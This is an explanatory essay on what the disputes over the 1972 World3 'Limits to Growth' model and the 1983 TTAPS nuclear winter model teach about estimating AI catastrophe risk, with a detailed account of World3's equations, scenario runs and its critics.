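# What the Limits to Growth and nuclear winter modelling disputes teach about AI risk estimates

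## Why two older computer models are compared with AI risk estimates

In 1972 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a computer model in which industrial society grows until it collapses. In 1983 five scientists published a model in which smoke from a nuclear war darkens and freezes the continents. Other researchers have attacked, defended and revised both ever since. People who now try to estimate the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe face the same difficulty as those two teams, because they want a number for something that has never happened.

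Most risk figures come from counting. An insurer, for example, estimates the chance of a house fire by dividing last year's fires by the number of houses. For the most severe global catastrophes the count is zero, so researchers cannot calculate a probability from past events, as Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute noted in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. Nor can they rely on experiments, because apocalyptic claims, as the astronomer Carl Sagan remarked, "are not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once". *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), a review of 67 published estimates, quotes Sagan's remark and describes a common alternative, in which researchers start from what people can observe, add assumptions, and work out what would follow. AI is harder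 still to study, because even indirect evidence about dangerous AI usually requires someone to build powerful AI, which adds to the danger if the danger is real. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) gives this as a reason to look for theoretical models.

*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) presented World3, the older of the two models. The team had built it for the Club of Rome, an informal group of about seventy scientists, industrialists, officials and others. Their main conclusion was that if growth in population, industry, pollution, food production and resource use continued unchanged, the world would reach the limits to growth within a hundred years. The "most probable result" would be a sudden and uncontrollable fall in both population and industrial capacity.

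The nuclear model appeared in *Science* as *Nuclear winter* (1983), by Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, and is usually called TTAPS after their initials. In many of their simulated wars of several thousand megatons, smoke and dust circled the earth within two weeks, average daylight fell to a few percent of normal, and land temperatures dropped to between −15 and −25 °C. They thought that exploding about 100 megatons over city centres might be enough to cause months of frost. The US National Academies published a new study of nuclear winter in 2025, their first comprehensive one since 1985, and a United Nations panel is due to report in 2027, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear winter* (2026).

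AI risk estimates come from several kinds of source. Researchers and executives quote figures for "p(doom)", shorthand for a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to determine it. Some people who quote a figure mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include lesser disasters. Other estimates come from surveys. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, a research group that polls AI researchers, gives a median answer in 2023 of 5% for something like human extinction, with 10% on one of four wordings. Others calculate dates from explicit models, as the AI 2027 team did for its 2025 scenario.

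### A town and its reservoir

The disputes depend on a few modelling terms, which a small invented example can introduce. Suppose a town draws its water from an underground reservoir of 1,000 units that rain does not refill. The town uses 10 units in the first year, and its use grows by 5% a year. After n years it has drawn 10 × (1.05ⁿ − 1) / 0.05 units, and the total passes 1,000 in the 37th year.

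The 1,000, the 10 and the 5% are parameters, the numbers that go into the model. The town's engineer read the 10 off a meter. The 5% came from calibration, which means the engineer tried different growth rates until the curve matched ten years of meter readings. But meter readings don't show how much water lies underground, so the 1,000 is a geologist's guess. The model's structure is the choice of which quantities to include and which ones affect which others. In this model, water use grows at a fixed rate and nothing else affects it.

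The engineer does a sensitivity analysis by changing the inputs and running the model again. The reservoir lasts until the 50th year if it holds twice as much water, only about twelve years longer. It lasts until the 56th year if it is the original size and growth is 2%. The date changes considerably, but the town always runs out of water, as it must at any positive growth rate.

Changing the model's structure can change that result. Suppose the price of water rises as the level drops, so that once half the water has gone, the townspeople use only 7% of what remains each year. The reservoir becomes half empty in the 26th year. After that, they use less each year, and the reservoir never quite empties.

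A back-test compares a model's output with what happened. If the engineer runs one in year 20, both versions score equally well, because they don't differ until year 27. A good fit before the turning point is therefore almost no evidence about whether the town will run dry. A comparison with the first ten years would be even weaker evidence, because the engineer chose the 5% to match those years.

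Meadows and colleagues relied heavily on the distinction between parameters and structure. They argued that World3's feedback loops affected its overall behaviour more than the exact numbers did, so better data might shift the date of a collapse without removing it. They also reported that the model broadly matched what was known about the years from 1900 to 1970. The reservoir makes their argument look reasonable for the parameters, but it also shows how much depends on having the right structure.

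Parameters can still cause large errors. Beard and colleagues describe two attempts to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research that makes influenza more dangerous. Both used the same simple model, which multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance of a biosecurity failure, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

### Offered as a scenario, read as a forecast

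The engineer might write, "If use keeps growing at 5% and nothing else changes, the reservoir will be empty in the 37th year." This is a scenario, a worked-out path with no claim about how likely it is. The sentence is still true if the town rations water next spring. "The town will run out of water in the 37th year" is a forecast, and rationing could make it false.

Both sentences use the same equations, but one also needs a probability for the "if", which the equations do not supply. If the engineer thinks there is a 30% chance that the town will carry on as before, and that it will not run dry otherwise, the forecast is a 30% chance of running dry. Someone has to judge the 30% separately, from knowledge of town politics more than of water. A journalist who shortens the engineer's sentence to "Town to run dry" has in effect set that probability at 100%.

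A public warning can also change the outcome, because people who take a threat more seriously may do more to reduce it. Beard and colleagues make this point, and generally read published estimates as assuming that mitigation continues at about its present level. A failed forecast is therefore hard to judge. If an engineer warns that a town will run out of water by year 40 and it doesn't, the warning may have led residents to save water, or the model may have been wrong.

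The MIT team tried to make this difference clear. They wrote that their graphs were "not exact predictions", deliberately left off the vertical scales, and said the exact timing of events in the "standard run", the model's baseline scenario, was not meaningful. They compared their aim to knowing that a ball thrown upwards will come down, without knowing where or when it will land. But "most probable result" is the language of forecasting, even with an "if" in front of it, so readers had some excuse for taking the book as a prophecy. The popular press also read it that way, seizing on its "dire predictions of future world collapse", as Hecox put it in *Limits to Growth Revisited*.

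Scenarios can also steer readers even when none of them is a forecast. According to *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026), every World3 path that relies on growth, capitalist or socialist, ends in collapse, so the design of the scenarios ranks one kind of development above the others. That criticism would apply even if all of World3's curves proved accurate.

TTAPS had a similar mixture of tones, calling its results "necessarily imprecise" and, in the same sentence, the "most probable" effects serious. Its results were conditional on a nuclear war, and a climate model cannot estimate how likely that is. Sagan (1983) nevertheless argued in *Foreign Affairs* that governments would have to cut their strategic arsenals to a small percentage of their size to rule out such a climatic catastrophe.

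P(doom), by contrast, is a forecast from the start, and it often comes without a written scenario. Listeners then cannot tell what the speaker assumed about how fast AI would develop or how governments would respond.

### Who has drawn the comparison

Writers who compare AI with nuclear technology mostly focus on treaties, deterrence and regulators. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 such works and sorted them into four areas: the early control of new technologies, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Disputes over climate models of nuclear war are not among them, but her main finding is still relevant to those disputes. She found that writers get value from the comparison without close similarity, although critics often dismiss it because AI is general-purpose software and a nuclear weapon is a physical object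 with one use. These writers borrow concepts, learn what is unlikely to work, and take ambitious proposals more seriously because statesmen once did. Hatz also repeats a warning from the historians she reviewed that one case is a very small sample and nobody can rerun it with a single thing changed.

Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, come closer to the modelling question. They tell the history of research on threats to human survival through the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has used since 1947 to show how close it thinks humanity is to destroying itself. They say nuclear winter is perhaps the case in which scientific concern about such threats most directly influenced policy. They draw lessons from this history for today's researchers, including those who study AI. They argue that someone must model extreme events, because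 waiting to observe them would do too much harm, and that scientists should argue for their findings in public even when this is controversial.

Beard and Bronson have weak evidence that any of this worked. The Doomsday Clock went from three minutes to midnight in 1984 to seventeen in 1991, and they give scientists part of the credit. But the Cold War ended in the same years, for many reasons, and the Clock reflects the opinion of the people who set it. Bronson was head of the *Bulletin* when the chapter came out in 2023. Their concession near the end is more useful for AI. They write that questions about the exact size and timing of these risks are "not amenable to precise answers", and that public demand for answers has encouraged some researchers to make claims that later events did not bear out. They add that they have heard few people in the field address this tension directly.

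Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack explicitly compare AI to nuclear winter in *Today's AI Threat* (2024), an article for the same *Bulletin*. They were responding to a one-sentence statement from May 2023 in which hundreds of AI researchers and executives called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack object that the comparison with nuclear war invites people to picture AI as a bomb, with sudden and total effects, and that such all-or-nothing thinking drove some of the most dangerous parts of the nuclear arms race. They prefer to see AI as a disruption of global systems, with uncertain effects that cascade between them, as in a nuclear winter. Their examples are disinformation, political polarization and synthetic media, harms that have already begun.

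The argument has some merit, since a society can fail in stages. But it understates the nuclear winter predictions. TTAPS predicted that smoke would circle the globe in two weeks and gave a possible threshold of only 100 megatons, and Sagan told readers of a Sunday magazine that human extinction was a real possibility. The signatories of 2023 ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a priority, which doesn't commit them to any view on how fast the harm would come. The larger difficulty is that physicists can calculate how much sunlight a given amount of smoke blocks, but no comparable calculation links disinformation to the breakdown of a society.

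In *The collapse of complex societies*, Matthew Butterick compares today's "AI doomers" with *The Limits to Growth* to argue that they belong to an intellectually serious tradition. They may, but that is not evidence that their forecasts are right.

In *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks* (2022), Baum and three colleagues compare AI with a wider set of risks: biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids. They conclude that extreme severity may not be enough to make people act, and that incentives and cultural outlook shape how people see a risk, perhaps most strongly when its size is uncertain. If they are right, many people who hear an estimate of AI risk have already chosen a side, and the estimate's effect on the debate needs to be judged separately from its accuracy.

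### What counts as clarifying a debate, and what as distorting it

Meadows and colleagues gave a good reason for writing such models down. They argued that decisions "cannot wait for perfect models" and that officials will act on some model anyway, even if it is only in their heads. Critics can inspect a written model line by line.

A model clarifies a debate when it exposes assumptions people hadn't noticed they were making, helps opponents locate their disagreement, or prompts someone to go and measure something. Two townspeople who argue over whether the reservoir is "in danger" may discover that they agree about its size and differ only over whether their neighbours will save water when the price goes up. If the predicted date of a shortage depends heavily on a geologist's guess, someone may drill a borehole to check it. Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist who co-wrote the 2025 National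 Academies study, gave an example of such clarification when she told the *Bulletin* that the work had made her realize how important the fuel at the detonation sites and the rise of the smoke are.

Readers can also look for distortion in the record. The plainest form is false precision, as when the council plans for exactly the 37th year although the geologist would just as readily have put the reservoir at 2,000 units. Another is neglecting what the modellers left out. Solomon named the absence of radioactive fallout as a major limitation of the 2025 study, and a reader who assumes that the cold is the only damage will underestimate the harm of a nuclear war. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics of AI forecasting make a similar but broader complaint that a preoccupation with speculative futures draws attention away from current problems with discrimination,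 privacy and labour rights.

A debate about a model can also turn into an argument about the modellers. According to Beard and Bronson, the nuclear winter scientists' decision to go to the media before their paper was published caused more controversy than the quality of their modelling. People who cannot check a model have good reason to ask who built it and why, but these questions distort the debate when they replace questions about what the result depends on, such as the smoke in nuclear winter.

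These tests don't measure whether the model was right. The town might drill because of a wrong guess about the reservoir, or the council might see a correct date and conclude that it has nothing left to find out.

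## How World3 worked and what it computed

The Club of Rome grew out of a meeting in Rome in April 1968, to which Aurelio Peccei, an Italian industrial manager, invited thirty people from ten countries. They thought that poverty, pollution, inflation and urban sprawl were connected, and that governments misunderstood these problems because they worked on them one at a time. The Club wanted a way to study them together, and in the summer of 1970 Jay Forrester, a professor at MIT, offered one.

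Forrester had started in automatic control engineering and then moved to MIT's management school, where he applied the same ideas to companies. For example, managers who react too late to a fall in sales lay off too many people and soon have to hire again. Forrester called the method system dynamics. It explains how something changes over time through stocks (such as the number of employees), flows (hiring and departures) and feedback loops, in which a change in one quantity leads to further changes in that same quantity.

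Forrester sketched a model of the world economy and environment on the flight home from a Club of Rome meeting, and it was running a few weeks later, as Brian Hayes recounts in *Computation and the Human Predicament* (American Scientist, 2012). The model, World2, had only five stocks: population, capital, the share of capital used in farming, natural resources and pollution. Forrester presented a global model to the Club at a two-week conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and published World2 in his 1971 book *World Dynamics*. Graphs from the book also appear in Forrester (1971), a paper based on testimony to a congressional subcommittee.

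The Club offered to sponsor the work, but Forrester preferred to continue independently. His former student Dennis Meadows, who was not yet thirty, put together a team to build a more detailed model, World3. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany paid for it despite its referees' doubts about the method, the likely results and Meadows. According to the historian Frank Uekoetter, the first choice as director was Hasan Ozbekhan, a co-founder of the Club, who stepped down after criticism of his proposal. Sources disagree on the size of the grant: the Club of Rome (2026) gives it as $200,000, while Krull, in a speech for the foundation, put it at nearly a million dollars. Someone may have confused the currencies, since $200,000 was worth about 730,000 German marks in 1970.

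Meadows and colleagues list 17 team members from six countries. Population, agriculture and pollution each had three people, resources had two, and capital had only one, although investment in capital drives much of the growth in the model.

Meadows and colleagues launched *The Limits to Growth* at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington on 2 March 1972. They published the equations in 1974, in a technical volume called *Dynamics of Growth in a Finite World*. Until then, most readers who wanted to check the model's assumptions had only the graphs, a large diagram and a few sample curves.

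### Five connected sectors

A diagram of World3 looks like plumbing, with stocks as tanks and flows as pipes with valves. The computer starts in 1900 and moves forward in small steps of time to 2100, updating each tank by the same rule:

stock now = stock before + time step × (inflow − outflow)

Hayes translated the whole program line by line for American Scientist and counted about 150 equations. Only 12 are for stocks, which cover four age groups of people, two kinds of capital, four measures of land and its fertility, one resource and one pollutant. Another 21 are for flows. The rest help calculate how fast those flows should run, and Hayes found most of the program's complexity in these equations.

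**Population.** Births add people to the youngest age group, and deaths remove them from all four. Life expectancy is a normal value multiplied by four factors, for food, health services, pollution and crowding. Hayes used the choice to multiply these effects rather than add them to show how much a small decision can matter. If the health factor fell to zero, multiplication would make life expectancy zero however well people ate, while addition would remove only the contribution from health. The program prevents a life expectancy of zero by keeping the value between 20 and 80 years. The number of children people want falls as they get richer, but with a delay, because the team thought social habits might take a generation or two to adjust.

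**Capital.** Industrial capital means factories and machines. They produce industrial output, part of which becomes more factories and machines. The rest goes to consumption, farming, and service capital such as schools and hospitals.

**Agriculture.** Food production depends on the area of farmland and the yield per hectare. Industrial output can raise both, but with steeply diminishing returns. In WorldDynamics, a modern version of the program that lists the original equations and tables, the first $40 of yearly inputs per hectare triples the yield, while raising inputs from $960 to $1,000 increases it by only 2%. Clearing a hectare of new land costs $1,500 when half the world's potential farmland is still uncultivated, and $7,400 when only a tenth remains. Erosion and the growth of cities reduce the area of farmland.

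**Nonrenewable resources.** World3 combines all ores and fuels into a single stock, which can only fall. Annual use equals population multiplied by use per person.

**Persistent pollution.** World3 uses one stock for all long-lived pollutants, such as lead, mercury and stable pesticides. Industry and farming add pollutants, and natural processes slowly break them down. These processes slow as pollution builds up. At 26 times the 1970 level, pollution takes twice as long to break down as in 1970.

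Two feedback loops produce the growth. More people have more babies, who grow up to have babies of their own, and more factories produce more output, which pays for more factories. Meadows and colleagues call this kind of loop positive and compare it to a bank account at 7% interest. A deposit of $100 earns $7 in the first year and $7.49 in the second, because the interest also earns interest. Deaths and worn-out machines create two negative loops, which slow growth. Most of the other links in World3 strengthen or weaken one of these four loops.

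Growth could level off smoothly at the limit if the negative loops acted at once, but in World3 many of them act late. Suppose a pollutant harms people 20 years after its release, and factories release 4% more of it each year. By the time anyone notices the harm, the factories are releasing 2.2 times as much as they did at the start, and the harm from those 20 years of releases is still to come. The team calculated that a population could also keep growing for as long as 70 years after average fertility dropped below two children per couple, because so many young people would not yet have become parents. These delays are why the model tends towards overshoot and collapse, in which growth passes what the world can sustain and a steep decline follows.

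### Curves drawn by hand

The team had no formulas for most of the relationships between sectors, so they drew a curve for each one, wrote down a few points along it as a table, and had the computer join the points with straight lines. Altogether, World3 contains more than 400 constants, starting values and table entries.

The Limits to Growth (1972) acknowledges that the evidence behind these curves varied a great deal. The curve for resource use per person was one of the better supported. It is S-shaped, rising steeply as countries industrialize and then flattening out, and the team based it on steel consumption in different countries and the history of steel and copper use in the United States. In the table, when the world is as rich as the United States was in 1970, each person uses about seven times the 1970 world average of resources. The curve therefore contains a forecast that poor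 countries will develop as the United States did, though the team presented it as a picture of current policies that users could change.

The team had almost no data on how pollution affects how long people live. Studies linking the concentration of a pollutant to death rates existed only for air pollution. The team argued that guessing was better than leaving the effect out, which would amount to assuming that pollution is harmless. They guessed that pollution at ten times the 1970 level would shorten lives by about 1%, at fifty times by 15%, and at a hundred times by 80%.

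They defended such guesses with a form of sensitivity analysis. They tried several plausible curves and, if the overall pattern of growth or collapse didn't change, chose a conservative one. This check is sensible but limited. World3 has a hundred or so causal links, and testing one guess at a time doesn't show what happens if several are wrong together. A curve that makes no difference in one run may also change the outcome of another. Pollution doesn't end growth in the standard run, so the pollution curve could be badly wrong there without anyone noticing, but pollution causes the collapse in several other runs.

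### How slow depletion becomes sudden decline

The standard run collapses because of resources, and the mechanism needs only a few equations. In simplified form, they are:

resource left = starting resource − all use so far

f = share of industrial capital needed to obtain resources, read from a table

industrial output = capital × (1 − f) × utilization / capital-output ratio

Utilization is the fraction of the capital in use. The capital-output ratio is the dollars of capital needed to produce one dollar of output a year. The most important quantity is f, the fraction of capital used to obtain resources. Miners take the rich and accessible ores first, so as the resource runs down, a country needs more drills, trucks and smelters to get each ton of metal, which leaves less capital to make anything else.

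For example, $300 of capital, all of it in use, with a capital-output ratio of 3 would produce $100 of output a year if resources cost nothing to obtain. In the software company Wolfram's version of World3, capital lasts 14 years on average and 43% of output goes to consumption. According to the tables in WorldDynamics, farming and services each take 10% when supplies match what people want. That leaves 37% of output for new industrial capital. About $21 of the $300 wears out each year, so capital grows only if investment exceeds that amount.

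| Resource left | f | Yearly output | Yearly change in capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | 0.05 | $95 | +4.6% |
| 50% | 0.10 | $90 | +4.0% |
| 40% | 0.20 | $80 | +2.7% |
| 30% | 0.50 | $50 | −1.0% |
| 20% | 0.70 | $30 | −3.4% |
| 10% | 0.90 | $10 | −5.9% |

In World3, using the first 40% of the world's resources has no effect on output, and using the next 10% has only a small effect. But as the remaining share falls from 40% to 30%, output from the same factories falls by more than a third. Growth turns into decline when about a third of the resources remain, because the economy can no longer replace its machines as fast as they wear out.

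Exponential growth also squeezes this change into a short time. The team assumed that in 1970 the world had a 250-year supply at that year's rate of use, and that 95% of the 1900 stock remained. If use had grown by 4% a year from then on, the stock would have fallen to 60% in about 2009 and to 30% in about 2022. For more than a century f would not have moved, and then it would have risen tenfold in 13 years. (In the model itself use slows down as output falters, so the last part takes somewhat longer.)

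Other links make the decline worse. Farms depend on industrial goods such as fertilizer, so food production falls when industrial output does. If food per person falls to half the desired level, the share of output that goes to farming doubles from 10% to 20%. In the example, that is enough to stop growth with 40% of the resource left, because only 27% of output remains for investment. Population keeps rising for a while because of the delays, so more people share the shrinking output.

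The sudden break in World3 comes from the shape of the curve for f, which is flat at first and then steep. If f rose in a straight line from 0.05 to 1, capital growth would begin to slow as soon as mining started and would stop with about 61% of the resource left, giving the world a long warning.

The team later changed this curve. The instructions for a later edition's doubled-resources run, which OpenModelica's *SystemDynamics.WorldDynamics.World3.Scenario 2* reproduces, include a table in which f stays at 0.05 until only 20% of the resource is left, and reaches just 0.1 at 10%. With that table, capital in the example would keep growing until about 6% remained. This is a large change in a number the team had largely had to judge for themselves, but with resource use growing at 4% a year, it would delay the turning point by only about eight years and make the fall afterwards even steeper.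 For this part of the model, at least, the team were right that better numbers would only shift the date. That conclusion doesn't extend to the equations themselves, which include no prices, for instance, and make resource use per person depend only on income unless someone changes the settings by hand. Economists soon attacked both choices.

### The runs in the 1972 book

The standard run assumes no major change in how the world has worked since 1900. Population rises from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 3.5 billion in 1970, close to the real figures, and industry, food and services per person grow exponentially. Then the resource mechanism takes effect. The printed graph has a vague time axis, but industrial output per person seems to peak in roughly the 2010s and population around 2030. Hayes writes that resources run out at about the middle of the century, and the website Resilience (2022) describes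 major disruptions starting in the first half.

To allow for the possibility that the world has more resources than they thought, the team doubled the starting stock and changed nothing else. On the 4% arithmetic above, doubling the stock delays the turning point by only about 17 years. In the full model, the extra years of industrial growth raise pollution so high that nature absorbs it more and more slowly, food production falls, and the death rate jumps. This collapse comes a few decades later than in the standard run, and Hayes describes it as worse.

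World3 has no single variable for technology because the team thought technologies such as contraceptives and oil rigs affect the world too differently to combine. Instead, the team added technologies one at a time, mostly as sudden improvements in 1975, and described some of its assumptions as more optimistic than realistic.

| What the team assumed | What ended growth |
|---|---|
| Resources doubled, and recycling cuts the need for new material to a quarter | Pollution |
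| The same, and pollution per unit of output falls to a quarter | Food shortage, once all the farmland is in use |
| The same, and crop yields double | Pollution, from a much larger industry |
| Recycling and pollution control, with perfect birth control instead of higher yields | Food shortage, a decade or two later than without birth control |
| All of these together | Depleted resources, pollution and falling food production, before 2100 |

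In the run with doubled yields, the average person worldwide briefly has almost as much industrial output as an American had in 1970. Each factory pollutes a quarter as much, but industry soon makes four times as much, so total pollution returns to where it started. At 4% growth, output quadruples in about 35 years, which cancels a fourfold improvement. The runs show convincingly that a single improvement, however large, cannot offset exponential growth for ever. They are much weaker evidence about technology that keeps improving, because the team did not include any in the model.

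The book then tests limits on growth itself. Holding population constant from 1975 is not enough, because industry keeps growing and uses up the resources. Also holding industrial capital constant from 1985 prevents the sudden collapse, but the economy slowly declines as resources run short. To get a lasting result, the team combines both limits with recycling, pollution control, more durable machines, better care of the soil, and a shift in spending from goods to food and services.

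In this stabilized run, population stays slightly above its level in the early 1970s. People have more than twice as much food as in 1970 and live to nearly 70. Average income is about $1,800, three times the world average at the time and half the American average. The world still uses up resources, but slowly enough for industry to adapt.

To hold population constant, the team set births equal to deaths, a rule they called "as mathematically simple as it is socially complicated". They also tried a gentler version, with perfect birth control, an average desired family of two children, and an economy that aims to keep output per person at its 1975 level. This version also reached a stable state, but with more people and a lower income per person. When they delayed the same policies until 2000, the policies no longer worked, and shortages of food and resources appeared before 2100. During the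 25-year delay, the modelled world used about as much of its resources as it would have used from 1975 to 2100 if the policies had started in 1975.

### What the team concluded and what they ruled out

Meadows and colleagues warned that growth would probably end in a sudden decline within a hundred years. Their other two main conclusions were that people could change the trends and set up a stable world that met everyone's basic material needs, and that the sooner they started, the better their chances would be. The evidence that such a world is possible comes from the stabilized runs, which show only that their levels of population and capital are consistent with one another and with the physical limits in the model. The team said the model could not show how to reach those levels.

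The case for an early start depends on the delays and on exponential growth, and it is probably the most robust of the three conclusions. It would hold for a wide range of starting stocks, provided that limits exist and growth continues until it reaches them.

The team were careful about prediction in some places and bold in others. After the technology runs, they wrote that they would not expect the real world to behave like any of the graphs, especially during a collapse, because the model bases its social behaviour on the years of growth. In the model, how many children people want and how they divide their spending follow the patterns of recent history. The team expected those patterns to change greatly once incomes began to fall, but left the changes out because they found them hard to imagine. They therefore claimed that each run was valid only until growth ends.

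Yet they also wrote that, without a major change in the system, growth in population and industry "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". They said "certainly" because they believed their errors made growth last longer in the model than it would in reality. They had chosen optimistic values wherever they were unsure, and had left out wars and epidemics, which might end growth earlier, but optimistic values support that certainty only if the model's structure is right.

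These statements support a weaker conclusion than the book's headline one. The team said World3 could give some information about whether growth would stop and what might stop it. The "sudden and uncontrollable decline" happens in the part of each graph that they had told readers not to rely on.

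## The attack on World3 and the replies, 1972 to 1982

A month after the launch of *The Limits to Growth*, Peter Passell, Marc Roberts and Leonard Ross (1972) reviewed it in the New York Times. They called it "an empty and misleading work" and summed up its method as "Garbage In, Garbage Out". Other reviewers soon followed, but the full equations of World3 did not appear until 1974, so some critics attacked World2, Forrester's smaller model, instead. They assumed that World3 had the same faults, which was only partly true.

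### Technology that stops improving

The Times reviewers mainly objected that the MIT team had treated problems and solutions differently. In the model, demand for food and ore grew exponentially, while technology could improve only by a fixed amount, so the reviewers said the team had built in the collapse. They wrote that better mining and recycling could at most double the model's resources. The team had allowed for more than that, because doubling the resources and cutting the need for new material to a quarter stretches the supply eightfold, but the objection applies to any fixed multiple.

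Some arithmetic shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose, as in World3, that in 1970 the world had enough resources to last 250 years at that year's rate of use, and that industrial output grows by 4% a year.

| Material needed per unit of output | How long the supply lasts |
|---|---|
| Stays the same | 61 years |
| Falls once, to a quarter | 95 years |
| Falls by 2% a year | 92 years |
| Falls by 3% a year | 133 years |
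| Falls by 5% a year | For ever |

In the last row, savings outpace growth, so the world uses slightly less each year. All its future use adds up to about 83 years' worth at the 1970 rate, so the world never reaches the limit.

In a 1972 note in *Science*, Robert Boyd added technology to World2 as a quantity that keeps growing, and the collapse disappeared. Thirteen researchers at the University of Sussex's Science Policy Research Unit then did something similar with World3 in a 1973 book, best known by its American title, *Models of Doom*. MacNeil (2025), in *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity*, quotes their finding that continuous technical progress had the effect of "indefinitely postponing the catastrophes". Christopher Freeman, who introduced the book, said technical change was central to their disagreement with MIT.

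The MIT team replied in the American edition that it was no surprise that exponential growth could continue once someone had added "exponential technologies" to the model. They objected to treating technology as a "cost free, purely beneficial, miraculous force". In their view, it arrives late and in jumps, and depends on what a society chooses to pay for.

Donella Meadows gave a fuller answer in Meadows, Richardson and Bruckmann's *Groping in the dark* (1982), a book about the first decade of world models. The team had sorted technologies into three groups. They built those already in wide use, such as modern medicine and better mining, into the ordinary equations. They added switches so that the user could turn on technologies that existed but countries might not adopt, such as recycling and pollution control. They left out discoveries that nobody could yet imagine.

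The team also tested two versions of the switches. In the first, a technology arrived at full strength on a chosen date and cost nothing. In the second, it started only when the need became serious, for instance when resource costs passed a certain level, and it took time and capital to develop. Donella Meadows reported that the first version, used in the 1972 book, gave much better results. The book's assumptions were thus more optimistic about the cost of technology than its critics acknowledged, though less optimistic about how long improvement could continue.

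Nobody had good evidence for the most important number, the rate at which the use of materials and the release of pollution would improve over the next century. The Yale economist William Nordhaus, in an interview in Willem Oltmans's *On Growth* (1974), cited studies in which output per unit of input had risen by 1.5% to 3% a year for a hundred years, but this measure covers labour and machines as well as materials. Even if the use of materials had improved that quickly, the supply in the table would last between 81 and 133 years. Boyd and the Sussex group showed that a finite stock does not by itself imply a collapse, but they did not show that a collapse was unlikely.

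The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. *Limits to the Growth Debate*, an economist's article in the magazine Resources, accepted that no growth trend can continue indefinitely. It denied only that global physical limits would matter within any period that was foreseeable or relevant to policy. On this view, the main question was whether the limits were fifty years away or several hundred.

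### Prices

The Times reviewers pointed out that a scarce metal becomes more expensive in the real economy. Buyers then use less of it or switch to something else, and companies look for new deposits. World3 has no prices. Nordhaus told Oltmans that the people in Forrester's model were "dumb lemmings" who kept going over the cliff.

The team said they had left prices out to simplify the model. They reasoned that a fall in supply raises the price, which causes people to respond. They linked supply directly to the response because the delay between them was negligible in a model covering 200 years. Real prices can be late or misleading, so the team argued that World3 made the world look more stable than it was. Donella Meadows added that free markets were far more common in modellers' equations than in the real world.

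This defence works for the farming sector, where a food shortage leads to land clearing and more investment in agriculture. It is much weaker for resources. When ore runs short in World3, the economy puts more capital into mining it, but the response economists cared about most, using less ore per unit of output, doesn't happen unless the user switches it on.

Extraction costs in World3 stay low for a long time and then jump, so a society that reacts only to today's costs gets almost no warning. But a mine owner who expects a shortage in twenty years has a reason to keep some ore in the ground and sell it later at a higher price, which makes ore more expensive now. This price rise could provide the warning that World3 lacks, but only if owners foresee the shortage, and they may not. Nordhaus also acknowledged that prices could not be expected to protect the air, which nobody owns.

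The critics also made forecasts. Passell, Roberts and Ross wrote that people would probably tap controlled nuclear fusion, "a virtually infinite source of energy", within fifty years. No fusion power station existed when that period ended in 2022.

### "Measurement without data"

Nordhaus made the most influential academic attack in *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973). He told Oltmans that he concentrated on World2 because no other model was generally available. He complained that Forrester had taken none of World2's 43 variables and 22 non-linear relationships from data or empirical studies.

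Nordhaus's main example was population. In World2, if food, crowding and pollution stay constant, a rise in material living standards makes the population grow faster. He plotted this relationship beside figures from real countries, and the two curves went in opposite directions because population growth tends to slow as people become richer.

Forrester, Low and Mass (1974), in *The debate on World dynamics*, replied that Nordhaus had compared a single relationship in the model with historical data in which several things were changing at once. If the model assumed, for example, that an extra $1,000 of income by itself raised population growth by half a percentage point, but that the crowding and pollution that came with it lowered growth by a full point, its results would show growth falling by half a point as income rose. According to Ugo Bardi, a chemist who strongly supports the modellers,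 when Forrester and his colleagues ran the whole of World2, the relationship between birth rates and income was broadly similar to the historical one (*Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems*, Resilience, 2018).

The reply was right that the graph did not refute World2, but it didn't show that Forrester's equation was correct. A model in which wealth itself leads people to have fewer children could match the same records. If people became rich and also cleaned up their pollution, population would grow quickly in Forrester's model and level off in the other. Nordhaus found that the difference was large. When he changed the assumption about births in a simplified World2, people became richer than they had ever been.

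The objection mostly does not apply to World3, although Nordhaus said that both books made the same assumption. In World3, as people become richer, they want fewer children after a delay. Wealth also lowers the death rate, so the population can still grow faster for a time, as it did in many countries during the twentieth century.

Another of Nordhaus's examples doesn't apply to World3 either. He wrote that if the world had twice as many blast furnaces and twice as many ore fields, the model's iron output would be four times as high. In World3, the share of capital needed to obtain ore depends on the fraction of the original stock that is left. A world that started with twice the ore and has twice the capital therefore produces exactly twice as much iron.

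His general charge about data is harder to dismiss, because calibrating a model to historical figures does not supply evidence for every curve in it. Resilience points out that both modelling teams had done such calibration, and that the Sussex group, who examined the data in detail, never said there were none. Nordhaus (1992) later softened the charge. But while World3's curve for resource use came from records of steel and copper, its curve linking pollution to length of life was largely a guess. Two of the Sussex researchers, Sam Cole and Ray Curnow, wrote that without firm evidence any such relationship "must be arbitrary". They did not blame the MIT team for the poor statistics, and hoped the model would lead someone to collect better ones.

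The MIT team accused its critics of attacking "the straw man of perfection". The team had a good case that guessing the size of an effect is better than leaving it out, but that is not a reason to trust the result.

Hayes asked in 2012 what separates the *Limits* model from the climate models that policymakers take more seriously. One difference is that physicists can measure in a laboratory how a gas absorbs heat and put the result into a climate model, but nobody can measure in a laboratory how many years a tenfold rise in world pollution would shorten people's lives by.

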